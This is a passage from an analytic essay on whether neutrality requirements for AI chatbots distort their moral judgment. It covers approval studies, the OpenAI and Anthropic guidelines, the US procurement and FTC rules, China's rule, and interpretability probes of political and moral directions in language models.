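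Instead of the gap between the two scores, a developer could compare their ratio, or choose the answer whose lower score is highest. In theory all three methods select the same answer if approval varies smoothly across answers and each side likes some answers more than the other side does. With only a few candidates, the methods can select different answers. Suppose one answer scores 0.70 with the first group and 0.60 with the second, while another scores 0.59 and 0.61. The second answer has the smaller gap, but choosing it lowers the first group's score by 0.11 and raises the second group's by only 0.01. Stray and colleagues tried all three methods on their data and found little difference.

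The researchers tested the definition on 20 divisive American issues, including abortion, gun control and deportation. For each issue they took ten questions, ranging from neutral to strongly slanted, nearly all from Reddit posts. Five models answered each question in their usual way. GPT-5.4 also wrote an argument for each side and a balanced answer that condensed the two arguments to equal length. This produced 1,600 answers of about 150 words each. They then recruited 7,434 people in the US, who stated their own positions and rated four answers each without knowing which model had written them. The table shows average approval over the 20 issues.

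| Answer | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, usual answer | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, usual answer | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4, usual answer | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok 4.1, usual answer | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Llama Maverick, usual answer | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.4, conservative argument | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4, liberal argument | 0.47 | 0.75 |
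| GPT-5.4, balanced answer | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The usual answers leaned liberal for every model but Grok. Liberals and conservatives gave Grok nearly equal scores on average, but its answers were on the frontier for only one issue in 20, because other answers usually pleased both sides more. The two sides' scores also differed widely on individual issues. Liberals liked Grok's answers on abortion and affirmative action more than conservatives did, and the reverse was true on deportation and taxing the wealthy.

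Balanced answers did much better. The two sides' approval of them differed by less than 5% on average, and they had maximum equal approval on 12 of the 20 issues. On average, people's approval was less than 10% lower for a balanced answer than for one that argued their own side.

Approval fell much more on some issues. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answers, which Stray and colleagues attribute to dislike of including the other side at all. One participant wrote of school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin". Others found it dehumanizing when answers applied cost-benefit analysis to moral problems. None of the 20 issues concerned animals. Abortion may be the nearest comparison, because one side also believes the choice gravely harms someone other than the person choosing. Committed opponents of factory farming might therefore dislike a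 balanced answer far more than the averages suggest.

The definition allows for disputes that are not between left and right. Positions on the death penalty and labour unions were only loosely related to the liberal-conservative divide, so the researchers defined the sides separately for each issue. A developer could do the same for eating meat, which divides people within parties as well as between them.

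### Approval, trust and correctness

High approval from both sides is good evidence that they trust an answer, but not that the answer is correct. In the invented example, the scores depend on what the raters already believe about meat, so they would be the same whether or not eating factory-farmed meat was wrong. Both groups might even approve of a comforting falsehood, such as the claim that a picture of a green field on the packet means the animals lived well.

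Approval also leaves out anyone who does not rate the answers. Animals have the most at stake in the meat question, but they can't rate the answers. Some issues in the study, including child labour, deportation and carbon taxes, raise a similar problem. The raters were people in the US, and children who might work longer hours, relatives abroad of people facing deportation, and future victims of climate change had no say in which answer counted as neutral.

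A moral minority can be left out too. The study assumed two sides per issue, but Stray and colleagues suggest a way to choose the sides from a population's opinions. If an answer presents *k* positions, every like-minded group that makes up at least 1/*k* of the population is guaranteed representation. They say explicitly that this represents people, not ideas. If 10% of people thought factory-farmed meat was wrong, their view would be guaranteed a place only if the answer presented at least ten positions. Once a group counts as a side, however, the definition gives its approval the same weight as a much larger group's. Stray and colleagues use this point to answer critics who say that formal equality protects the powerful. Equal weight would help people who object to factory farming if they were recognised as a side, but it would help the chickens only indirectly.

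They reply to the objection that approval is not truth by saying that their definition applies to disputes about values, such as whether to tax carbon, and not to disputes about facts, such as whether the climate is changing. They argue that a question that depends on contested values has no single objective answer. They also expect people to disapprove of misleading arguments, which would push answers towards accuracy, but they leave testing that prediction to future research.

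The reply about values depends on the assumption that two answers are equally good if people don't agree on one. A defender of the distortion argument would deny this. Even if people never agree about factory farming, one side may still have the better reasons, and perhaps only one of the two views would survive reflection.

Their other reply is more convincing. They think the purpose of neutrality is to keep both sides' trust, as a mediator must, and that opponents are better off sharing one trusted source than relying on rival ones. They do not think every AI system should be neutral. Trust may even help moral reflection, because someone who would close a chatbot that condemned eating pork might read a balanced answer to the end, including the part about how the pigs live. Maximum equal approval is therefore a reasonable standard for what a widely used chatbot says, but a bad one for what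 a model concludes, because a model that judged moral truth by approval would have to change its conclusions whenever the raters changed their minds.

### Professional reticence

People in some professions already reach conclusions that they don't state. A vegetarian teacher can lead a class discussion of factory farming without telling the pupils her view. She still has one, and she still uses her judgment when she corrects factual mistakes and gives the best mark to the best-argued essay, even if it defends eating meat. If a pupil suggested hurting the class hamster for fun, she would say at once that it was wrong. Likewise, a judge who thinks a law unwise can apply it without saying so in the ruling.

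The teacher has good reasons for her silence. She wants the pupils to learn to think for themselves, she has authority over them, and families of all opinions need to trust the school. These reasons apply at least as strongly to a chatbot that talks to millions of people. OpenAI's Model Spec similarly calls forming opinions a core part of human autonomy and says an assistant's goal is "to assist humanity, not to shape it".

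If neutrality training taught only this kind of reticence, the distortion argument would lose its third premise, that neutrality interventions change what a model concludes as well as what it says. But a teacher forms her view before deciding not to share it, and training does not follow that order. Anthropic uses its constitution at various stages of training, and Claude uses it to construct training data, so lessons about when to hold back and how to reason can shape the same parameters. A model that practises writing balanced answers may learn to withhold its conclusions or not to form them.

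Reticence also has to be honest. A teacher who has an opinion can truthfully say "I'd rather not tell you," but not "I have no opinion." The Model Spec accepts a model replying that it has no opinions when a user asks whether it believes in affirmative action. If the model reaches a definite conclusion whenever it works through the question, that reply is misleading, and the same document tells models not to mislead people. Declining to give a view would be just as neutral.

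A model also cannot rely on reticence when a task requires it to make a choice. If a company asks a model to order lunch for a conference and gives no guidance about the menu, the model has to decide whether to order factory-farmed chicken.

Researchers could test whether neutrality training changes a model's moral judgment or only makes it reticent. OpenAI lets users and developers override the default of not taking sides, so researchers could lift that restriction, ask a model for its reasoned verdict on eating meat and many other questions, and compare its answers with those it gave before the training. If the verdicts and the quality of the reasoning were unchanged, the training would have affected only what the model said. Worse reasoning, or a drift towards the midpoint between opposing views without any new reasons, would support the distortion argument.

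### Where developers draw the line

OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec tells models to answer factual questions according to the best evidence. On moral questions such as whether euthanasia should be legal, models should generally describe the laws, norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. But they should clearly say that fundamental violations of human rights, such as genocide and slavery, are wrong, and they should answer directly where there is no moral ambiguity. In one of its examples, the question is whether it would be acceptable to misgender one person to prevent a nuclear war, and the only correct answer is yes. OpenAI admits that its approach leaves models neutral on some topics that people consider morally wrong.

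Factory farming would almost certainly be one of those topics. The closest example in the document is a question about whether to adopt a dog or buy one from a breeder. The approved answer gives advantages of both. Another answer recommends adoption because shelters kill many animals and some breeders put profit before welfare, and OpenAI rejects it as too moralistic. Harm to animals can't count as a violation of human rights, however strong the argument against it, so an animal question could count as settled only under the rule about moral ambiguity. That rule would probably cover torturing a cat for fun but not a practice that most people pay for.

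OpenAI replaced this version on 29 October 2026. The new one is reorganised around five values, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The treatment of moral questions has probably not changed much. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new and old versions philosophically and practically similar. The two smaller updates in between, summarised in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, mainly concerned teenagers, false premises and the limits of what models can do.

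In March 2026 OpenAI explained that it does not want models to decide which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, because that would put OpenAI in the position of "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The concern is reasonable, but OpenAI cannot avoid moral judgments altogether. It made one when it treated slavery differently from euthanasia, and another when it chose human rights as the dividing line.

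In its constitution, which it calls the final authority on its vision for Claude, Anthropic has Claude present both sides of a question when empirical or moral consensus is lacking. On meat, the result is much the same as under OpenAI's rule, because people plainly disagree. But the two rules could later give different results. If nearly everyone came to reject factory farming, the question would count as settled under Anthropic's rule without any change to the text. Until then, Claude would present both sides even if the arguments against factory farming were already decisive.

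Models do not always answer directly when people think they should. Fisher and colleagues also thought that questions about basic rights needed a direct answer and no attempt at neutrality. They turned articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into 48 opinion questions and put them to several models. GPT-4o answered directly 64.6% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave several viewpoints on 68.8% of the questions and avoided another 16.7%. Both models are obsolete, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is older than the constitution, and the AI grader that sorted the answers matched human checkers only 75% of the time. Even so, critics of neutrality training fear that a model will treat basic human rights as a subject with two sides, and this result is an example.

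## What governments ask for when they require neutral AI

A government can refuse to buy models it considers slanted, or penalise companies that offer them to the public. The United States now does the first, and one of its agencies has proposed a version of the second. The American rules rely on words such as "neutral", "objective" and "ideological" without defining them, so the rules' effect on a model's moral judgment depends on which standard of neutrality officials apply.

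### The executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (White House, 2025), on 23 July 2025. It allows federal agencies to buy only language models whose developers followed two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to be truthful when a user wants factual information or analysis, and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires models to be nonpartisan tools that do not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally encode "partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

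The order describes three failures. One model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders when users asked for pictures of them. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for people of other races. A third told a user not to misgender anyone, even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

Each example relies on a different norm. The pictures were historically inaccurate, the refusal treated similar requests differently, and the answer about misgendering was morally wrong. Nobody could show that this answer was wrong by checking a fact or finding the midpoint between two parties, so the White House evidently accepts that some moral answers have better support than others. The misgendering example is persuasive because almost everyone agrees about it, but the order gives officials no method for moral questions that people disagree about.

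### What vendors must disclose

The order left the details to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal spending. Its director, Vought (2025), set them out in memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. He told agencies to include both principles in every new contract for a language model. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give staff a way to report outputs that violate the principles. National security systems are exempt, although Vought encourages agencies to apply the memorandum to them where feasible. The memorandum expires in December 2027, two years after it was issued, unless OMB decides otherwise.

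A vendor must provide at least four things:

- its policy on acceptable uses
- a summary of the model, its training data or the system around it, which often includes known risks and test scores
- guidance for users
- a way for users to complain about outputs that violate the principles

An agency can ask for more, especially if the public will use the model. It can request the system prompt, a description of the content filters and the results of the vendor's own bias tests. It can also ask whether the vendor changed the model to comply with the rules of any government other than the US federal government, such as a state or a foreign country.

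These documents do not specify which norm an agency should use. Vought's example of a bias test is a set of paired prompts on political topics. This suggests a norm of equal treatment, which allows a model to reach firm moral conclusions. Vought also restates the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI", so the memorandum does not single out any ideology.

### The contract terms

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many federal agencies use, tried to turn the principles into standard contract terms. Its March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), was stricter than the order. It banned contractors from intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgments and left out the order's exceptions for judgments that users prompt or can see. Read literally, the ban would cover a partisan speech that an official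 had asked the model to write.

Another provision in the draft, unrelated to politics, could have affected models' moral conduct. It barred models from refusing requests because of their developers' discretionary policies, though the draft did not require anyone to retrain a model or alter its weights. A contractor might therefore have had to remove a filter or instruction that blocked a lawful task on ethical grounds, but not a refusal the developer had trained into the model.

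GSA also reserved the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content" using its own benchmarks, which it would not have to show the contractor. BSA, a software industry association, asked the agency to use widely available tests instead. Without seeing a test, a developer cannot know whether it rewards equal treatment or closeness to the political midpoint. The safest response for the developer would be to train the model to avoid any judgment that a grader might call ideological, even if the judgment is well reasoned.

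In June GSA published a second draft. Only the section on unbiased AI became stricter, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA issues a revised proposed clause governing AI data safeguarding requirements*. BSA wanted GSA to require only commercially reasonable efforts and to recognise that government customers share responsibility for how a model behaves. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia also objected to the draft, according to Will (2026) in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*.

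GSA then dropped much of the neutrality requirement. The table compares the drafts with the final wording, which Will (2026) describes in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor's duty | Make "commercial efforts" to ensure that the model follows the principles | Ensure that the model follows the principles | Make "reasonable efforts" to have the model prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity |
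| Ban on encoding partisan or ideological judgments | Yes | Yes | No |
| Government's right to suspend use | Until the contractor fixes the problem | Until the contractor fixes the problem | At any time |

The clause became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October 2026. GSA issued it as a class deviation, a change to its purchasing rules that can take effect before formal rulemaking. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, GSA planned to add the clause to its standing supply contracts on 6 November, with formal rulemaking to follow.

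GSA can still test for unsolicited ideological content and ask for documents about the "unbiased AI principles", though the clause no longer lists those principles. Agencies must also still follow the executive order, so both principles continue to govern what they buy. In *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law, welcomes the changes and calls the original requirement technically and contractually unworkable. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, supports testing for bias but objects that "ideological content" could mean very different things to different people.

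### Is it ideological to conclude that discrimination is wrong?

The order lists discrimination by race or sex among the faults of DEI. An official could hardly forbid as ideology the mere conclusion that such discrimination is wrong without condemning the order too.

People disagree more about what counts as discrimination. Suppose a manager at a federal agency asks a model to review a hiring test that rejects twice as many women as men and does not predict job performance. The model replies that the test discriminates against women, even if nobody intended it to. This reasoning resembles ideas that the order counts as part of DEI, such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Officials might disagree about whether the reply is ideological or a sound review of the test.

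The exception for judgments that users prompt may protect the reply, but it can be read in two ways. If asking about a subject is enough to prompt a judgment, the exception covers almost any relevant answer, and the ban only stops models from offering opinions on subjects the user hasn't raised. If the user must ask for that particular judgment, the model could not call the manager's test discriminatory unless she had asked whether it was. The first reading makes more sense, because a model is of little use for reviewing work if it can point out only the problems the user already suspects.

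The other exception covers judgments that are readily accessible to the user. The White House instructed OMB to let vendors meet the transparency requirement for ideological judgments by disclosing system prompts, specifications or test results. A developer that published a rule that its model should oppose discrimination would therefore have a good case that it had complied. Fisher and colleagues would call this system transparency. Disclosure doesn't require changing the model's conclusions, so the distortion argument is much weaker against this reading of the order than against GSA's drafts.

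### Leans that nobody intended

The order bars developers from intentionally encoding judgments. Ceron and colleagues' data suggest that much of a model's left-right lean comes from pretraining, before anyone has trained it to follow a guideline. A developer who did not intend that lean has not broken the ban. But the order's requirement that models be neutral does not mention intent, and GSA's tests examine only outputs, so they cannot distinguish a deliberate lean from an accidental one. ACT (2026), an industry group, asked GSA to clarify that the principles do not cover "ordinary, good-faith training-data decisions".

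Attempts to correct a lean are always intentional. When Anthropic rewards answers that express respect for traditional values, for example, it deliberately trains a value judgment into the model. Under a strict reading of the order, the correction could be a clearer violation than the lean. Publishing the training aim would again help the developer, because users could then see the judgment.

### When the two principles conflict

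A true answer can favour one party. If a candidate claims that crime doubled last year when reliable figures show that it fell, truth-seeking requires a model to correct the claim. A grader who counts criticisms of each party might mark the correction as partisan, particularly if one party's candidates made more false claims that year.

The order has no rule for cases where a fact helps one political side. It describes DEI as displacing truth, which implies that removing ideology always makes a model more accurate. That doesn't hold in these cases. Truth-seeking should take priority on factual questions, since a model that hid crime figures to seem balanced would be misleading the user for political reasons.

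Moral questions are harder because the truth-seeking principle applies only when users want "factual information or analysis". If "analysis" includes moral reasoning, a model asked whether the death penalty is just should give the conclusion the arguments best support. Otherwise, only the neutrality principle applies, and the order does not protect a well-supported moral conclusion that an official considers partisan. GSA's final clause has the same gap. It requires contractors to prioritise accuracy and objectivity when users seek facts or analysis, but the government may still test for ideological content.

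### Undisclosed steering as deception

On 1 July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, proposed its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, which would cover companies that market AI to anyone, not just the government. US law prohibits businesses from misleading reasonable consumers about things that affect their decisions. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* quotes the FTC's view that companies probably deceive consumers if they steer a system away from the objectives that users set or reasonably expect without disclosing it. The FTC assumes that users expect truthful and accurate answers.

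The standard here is what the user expects. Suppose a manager asks a model to rank job applicants by how well they would do the work, but the developer has secretly trained it to also even out the numbers of men and women. The manager did not get the ranking she asked for and has no way to notice. That is a good reason to call the practice deceptive, even if evening out the numbers is a worthy aim.

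People's expectations are less clear when they ask a moral question. Someone who asks a model whether euthanasia should be legal may want its honest conclusion or a fair summary of the debate. If the model has reached a conclusion but is trained to claim it has none, that training is itself a form of undisclosed steering. A company could avoid the problem by telling users that its model withholds its opinions on such questions.

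According to Reed Smith, the FTC would require companies to tell users repeatedly, clearly and conspicuously that a system puts other objectives ahead of what they asked for. A long rulebook on a company's website might satisfy a federal buyer but not the FTC. Steptoe's *FTC proposes policy statement addressing AI accuracy under state AI laws* explains that the FTC's theory applies to intentional steering, whatever the motive, so unintended bias would probably fall outside it.

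One possible motive is compliance with state law. The FTC's announcement cites Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, which the agency thinks coerces companies into changing outputs to advance the state's "ideological objectives". The FTC argues that federal law overrides such laws where they conflict. Reed Smith notes that the FTC is concerned about a provision that makes AI companies liable for discriminatory outcomes when customers use their products. So at least one federal agency treats some rules against discrimination as a possible source of distortion.

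ACLU (2026), a comment from the American Civil Liberties Union, rejects this. It argues that turning down a job applicant is conduct, which the law may regulate, and that consumers can reasonably expect AI tools to obey the law. The ACLU adds that discrimination is often inaccurate as well as unfair. For example, a LinkedIn algorithm promoted men over women because men searched for jobs more aggressively, which had nothing to do with qualifications.

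In that example, removing the discrimination would also make the ranking more accurate. But if a test predicts job performance well and still rejects more people from one group, equalising the results may make the predictions worse. Whether that is worth doing is a moral question that cannot be settled by a duty to be accurate.

Both FTC commissioners voted to seek comments on the statement, and the comment period closed on 31 July. The Federal Register still listed the statement as a proposal at the end of August, and no final version seems to have appeared since.

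### Should the state judge accuracy?

The White House argues that Americans of all ages will use AI to learn and find information, and that a hidden agenda can distort what they are told. It accepts that the government should hesitate to regulate private models, but thinks agencies have an obligation not to buy models that sacrifice truth to ideology. The argument is most convincing for public services such as a benefits office, because they serve people of every party and a claimant who dislikes the chatbot's politics cannot apply elsewhere.

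Critics of the FTC's proposal think it would make the state a judge of truth. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, write that the government may not install itself as "the arbiter of truth". The think tank TechFreedom makes the most detailed legal argument. Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026), in *Comments of TechFreedom*, maintain that an AI system's answers are usually its developer's speech, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects. They accept that the FTC can act against a company that recommends products because of a hidden financial interest, but point out that it has never policed ordinary speech for objectivity. In 2004 its chairman declined to investigate whether Fox News was "Fair and Balanced", because he could not do so without evaluating the news itself. Szóka and colleagues think the FTC also could not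 have enforced the 1922 Encyclopedia Americana's promise of "scholarly impartiality".

They also cite *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 case about social media in which the Supreme Court wrote that it is "no job for government" to decide the right balance of private expression. The FTC concedes in a footnote that the line on bias "may be difficult to draw", but says that forcing a system to put one ideological objective above everything else clearly crosses it. The ACLU objects to the disclosure option too, arguing that an open-ended duty to disclose would let officials police editorial choices.

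The FTC could sometimes prove deception without deciding which answers are true, by showing that a company's internal instructions contradicted what it had told users. In the hiring example, the secret instruction to even out the numbers would be enough. This does not work for a general promise that a model is objective. To show that an answer about euthanasia broke that promise, the FTC would have to say what an objective answer was, and it has no special competence to do so.

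The constitutional objection is weaker against the executive order, because a government has more freedom to choose what it buys than to control what companies tell everyone else. GSA's March draft provided for tests of the system as configured for government users, so a company could sell agencies a special version and leave its public model unchanged. But training a separate model is expensive. If companies retrain a single model to satisfy federal buyers, the government's norm will also shape the answers private users receive.

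### China's rule

China requires companies that offer generative AI to the public to uphold "core socialist values" rather than stay neutral between ideologies. The rule is in its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect in August 2023. There are twelve of these values, including patriotism, harmony, equality and the rule of law. The same article bans content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, and requires companies to take measures against discrimination by ethnicity, belief, sex and other characteristics.

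A technical standard published in 2024 uses test scores to measure compliance with the rule. A model must refuse at least 95% of the questions in one set and no more than 5% of those in a second set, which covers subjects such as China's political system, history and culture. A company therefore cannot comply by making its model avoid politics altogether. Even if a model's careful reasoning led to the conclusion that one-party rule was unjust, its developer would have to train that conclusion away or hide it.

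The American order is far milder because it applies only to what agencies buy, and developers can meet much of it through disclosure. Still, the only ideology it names is one the administration opposes. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Will that even GSA's pared-back wording could be "broadly interpreted" by an administration with a political agenda. A later president could replace "DEI" with "nationalism" in the neutrality principle and leave the rest unchanged.

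## Whether moral and political content can be separated inside a model

Tests of a model's outputs, such as those GSA may run, cannot show whether neutrality training has changed the model's conclusions or only its wording. Researchers can learn more by examining the model's internal activations. If political and moral content are separate in those activations, a developer could in principle remove a political lean without changing the model's moral judgment, but if they overlap, removing the lean could damage that judgment too.

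### How a probe finds a direction

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer it encodes what it has read so far as a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model that Meta released in 2024. A probe is a simple classifier that reads one of these lists. Researchers can use a probe to find a direction for political party in four steps:

1. They collect texts whose labels they know, such as tweets by Republican and Democratic politicians.
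2. They run each text through the model and record the numbers at one layer.
3. They train the probe to tell the parties apart. The probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, and training adjusts the weights until Republican texts tend to score high and Democratic texts low.
4. They test the probe on texts that were not in its training set.

The list of weights is the direction. In an imaginary model with only two activations per layer, the party direction might be (0.6, 0.8). A text with activations (2, 1) would have a party score of 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.

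*Steering the Language Axis* (2026) points out that a successful probe shows that the information is present in the model, but not that the model uses it when it writes. A model might encode that a tweet came from a Republican and still answer a question about taxes as it would have otherwise.

The probe may also have learned a feature that is only correlated with the label. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) trained classifiers that did not use a concept, and found that probes still detected the concept whenever a correlated feature was present. For example, if Republicans in Congress tweeted more about farming, a probe trained to detect party would partly detect farming. There also isn't always a single direction to find. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a study of medical errors by language models,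 two methods produced different directions that sorted the errors with almost equal accuracy (51.2% and 51.5%).

*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes two checks. Researchers can give words random labels, and if a probe learns those too, its success with the real labels means little. They can also remove the direction the probe finds and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

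Removal is one form of steering, which means changing the activations along a direction while the model writes. In the two-number example, adding the party direction once raises the text's score from 2 to 3. Removing the direction means subtracting it twice, which leaves (0.8, −0.6) and a score of zero. If steering consistently changes the model's text, the direction can influence what the model writes.

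That is better evidence than a probe provides, but it doesn't show that the direction has the same influence in ordinary use, because steering can produce activations the model would never reach by itself. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) found that steering could make models perform tasks even where a standard method of reading the activations did not detect the task. It also cites evidence that steering can work through normally dormant pathways.

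### A party direction in Llama 3.1 8B

*The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) is the most detailed study of a party direction. Tam trained probes on the assistant version of Llama 3.1 8B, using 190,491 tweets that members of the US Congress posted between 2016 and 2023. The earliest of the model's 32 layers held little information about party. At layer 18, the probe gave a Republican's tweet a higher score than a Democrat's about 93.5% of the time. When Tam asked the model which party a tweet came from, it was right 64.4% of the time. The model seems to encode more about party than its answers reveal, although the two figures measure different things and some tweets, such as a senator's yearly "Happy Festivus", have no party content.

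*Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) also found political directions in this model, using a different kind of probe that was up to 90% accurate. Steering the model along these directions shifted its Political Compass scores under all 11 wordings of the prompt.

*The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) then compared the assistant with its base model. Tam gave both models 84 unfinished sentences about politics, history, science and everyday life, such as "Abortion access in America should be..." and "The best way to cook a steak is...", and recorded the party score of each at layer 18.

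| Party scores on the 84 prompts | Base model | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | −0.500 | −0.011 |
| Highest | 1.253 | 0.388 |
| Spread between them | 1.753 | 0.399 |
| Standard deviation | 0.235 | 0.070 |

The spread shrank more than fourfold, and the writing changed too. The base model continued sentences about the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and the American Civil Liberties Union in each organisation's own voice, while the assistant described both from the outside. On abortion, the base model wrote that access should be "a right, not a privilege", while the assistant called the topic complex and listed arguments on each side. The two models gave similar advice about steak, a non-political topic.

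Yet the assistant still represented the difference between the parties. Tam had trained the probe on the assistant's own activations, and the probe could not have sorted the tweets so well if post-training had erased that difference.

To see what had changed, Tam used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into a small number of simpler features. Five features responded to recognisable partisan themes, such as attacks on Joe Biden or progressive law-making. These features were active on a few of the 84 prompts in the base model and on none in the assistant. Tam then added some of the features artificially. With the anti-Biden feature added, the base model called federal diversity programmes "a joke", but the assistant still described them neutrally. Tam concludes that post-training disconnected the partisan structure from the model's writing but did not delete it.

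The evidence that the structure survived is good, but the shrinking spread is harder to interpret. Tam warns that the base model's scores have no definite party meaning, because the probe learned its direction from the assistant alone. The assistant's activations also became more alike in general. Across all the prompts, it used only 244 different features, compared with 706 in the base model, so some of the shrinkage may have nothing to do with politics. Measuring the spread along an unrelated direction would help to show how much of the shrinkage is specific to politics.

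The party score also partly measures style. The assistant's average score was 0.169, on the Republican side, although its answers were neutral. About two thirds of this was a constant that reflected the average tweet in the data. The feature that contributed most responds to formal writing with numbered points. Of the 20 tweets that Tam examined for this feature, 18 were by Republicans. The assistant's training encouraged this style, so the probe scored its answers as slightly Republican.

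Tam also reports that adding a feature moved the party score equally in both models, and takes this to mean that the assistant's representations still respond. But the feature is a fixed list of numbers, and adding it changes the score by the same amount in any model, so the equal shift is not evidence that they respond. "Disconnected" may be too strong, because steering along the whole party direction changed the assistant's answers in the earlier study.

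Finally, these results come from one small model from 2024. Meta trained it on example answers and comparisons between answers, without reinforcement learning, and other training methods might produce a different internal structure.

### What the result means for premise (3)

Premise (3) of the distortion argument is that neutrality interventions change a model's conclusions as well as its outputs. In Llama 3.1 8B, post-training changed the model's outputs more than its internal representations. This counts against the most worrying version of the premise, in which training destroys the distinctions a model needs to reason about politics.

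However, Tam did not measure the models' conclusions. An assistant that lists arguments for and against abortion may no longer favour a side, or it may still favour one without stating it. Many chatbots lean left when a test requires them to choose, as one would expect if their conclusions still leaned left. Tam suggests instead that forcing a choice may create the lean.

Some argue that removing political bias would distort a model's moral judgment, and others that it would improve it. If training changes only what a model says, both arguments are equally weakened, because the model's judgment stays the same. However, Llama's post-training was general training for an assistant, and a developer who rewarded political balance directly might change more.

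### Directions for moral concerns

Most research on moral content inside models uses moral foundations theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues developed. According to the theory, people's moral judgments draw on at least five concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity (also called purity). Some versions add liberty. Care and fairness protect individuals, while loyalty, authority and sanctity hold groups together. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that liberals give more weight to care and fairness, while conservatives weigh the five more equally. The theory is descriptive and does not settle what people ought to care about.

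If models organised moral content into these two groups, the difference between the groups would be an obvious place for moral and political content to overlap.

Models acquire much of their moral content before post-training. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) had four base models label everyday moral claims without human examples, using a method that searches for the set of labels that fits together best. The labels matched those of crowd workers at least 81% of the time, more often than the answers of the models' assistant versions did. However, agreement with crowd workers measures ordinary moral opinion rather than reflective moral judgment.

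*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) looked for the five foundations in seven base models and their assistant versions. The researchers used a language model to expand a published set of short scenarios to about 200 for each foundation, plus about 200 in which someone breaks a social convention but does nothing immoral. To get a direction for care, for example, they subtracted the average activations for the convention scenarios from the average for the care scenarios. They then used the directions to score Reddit posts that people had already labelled by foundation.

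All five directions separated moral posts from non-moral ones in every base model, but often weakly. In the typical base model, a post about authority scored higher than a non-moral post 61% of the time, and a post about loyalty 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Steering along the directions had a clearer effect on behaviour, changing the models' answers to a moral questionnaire as expected in 68 of 70 cases.

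Post-training also changed these representations. It made care stand out more in Llama 3.1 8B, the same model in which Tam found that the party direction survived, and made all five foundations less distinct in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. So Tam's finding about party can't be assumed to hold for moral content. Yu and colleagues did not isolate the part of post-training that encourages political balance, so their results don't show whether that part contributed to the changes.

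The moral foundations did not fall into the two groups the theory predicts. Loyalty and authority were close together in all 14 models, as expected, but fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 of them, and sanctity was usually far from the other foundations.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, measured the angles between moral directions in three small base models from the research institute Ai2. The directions came from six probes, one for each moral foundation, including liberty. Each probe was trained on pairs of sentences, one moral and one neutral, of similar length and topic. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. When they are at right angles, moving along one does not change the score on the other. In the main model, the average cosine was 0.26 between moral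 directions and 0.013 between directions for six non-moral concepts, such as grammatical tense and number.

The moral directions are therefore distinct but share a component. That component may be emotional charge rather than morality, since sentences about cruelty or betrayal are also upsetting. Reblitz-Richardson names a control that would distinguish the two, but did not run it.

This study found no sign of the theory's two groups either. Care most often paired with sanctity, which belongs to the other group. But the statistical test was too weak to rule the groups out. There are only ten ways to divide six foundations into two sets of three, so even a perfect match with the theory could not have produced a p-value below 0.10, and researchers usually require one below 0.05.

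Moral judgment also requires weighing the foundations against one another, as well as detecting them. Reblitz-Richardson trained further probes on 300 dilemmas that set one foundation against another, such as one in which a nurse breaks protocol to relieve a dying patient's pain. The directions for the two competing foundations accounted for only about 12% of a dilemma's direction. Neutrality training could disturb whatever the model uses to weigh the foundations, even if it left each of them intact.

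### From moral values to political positions

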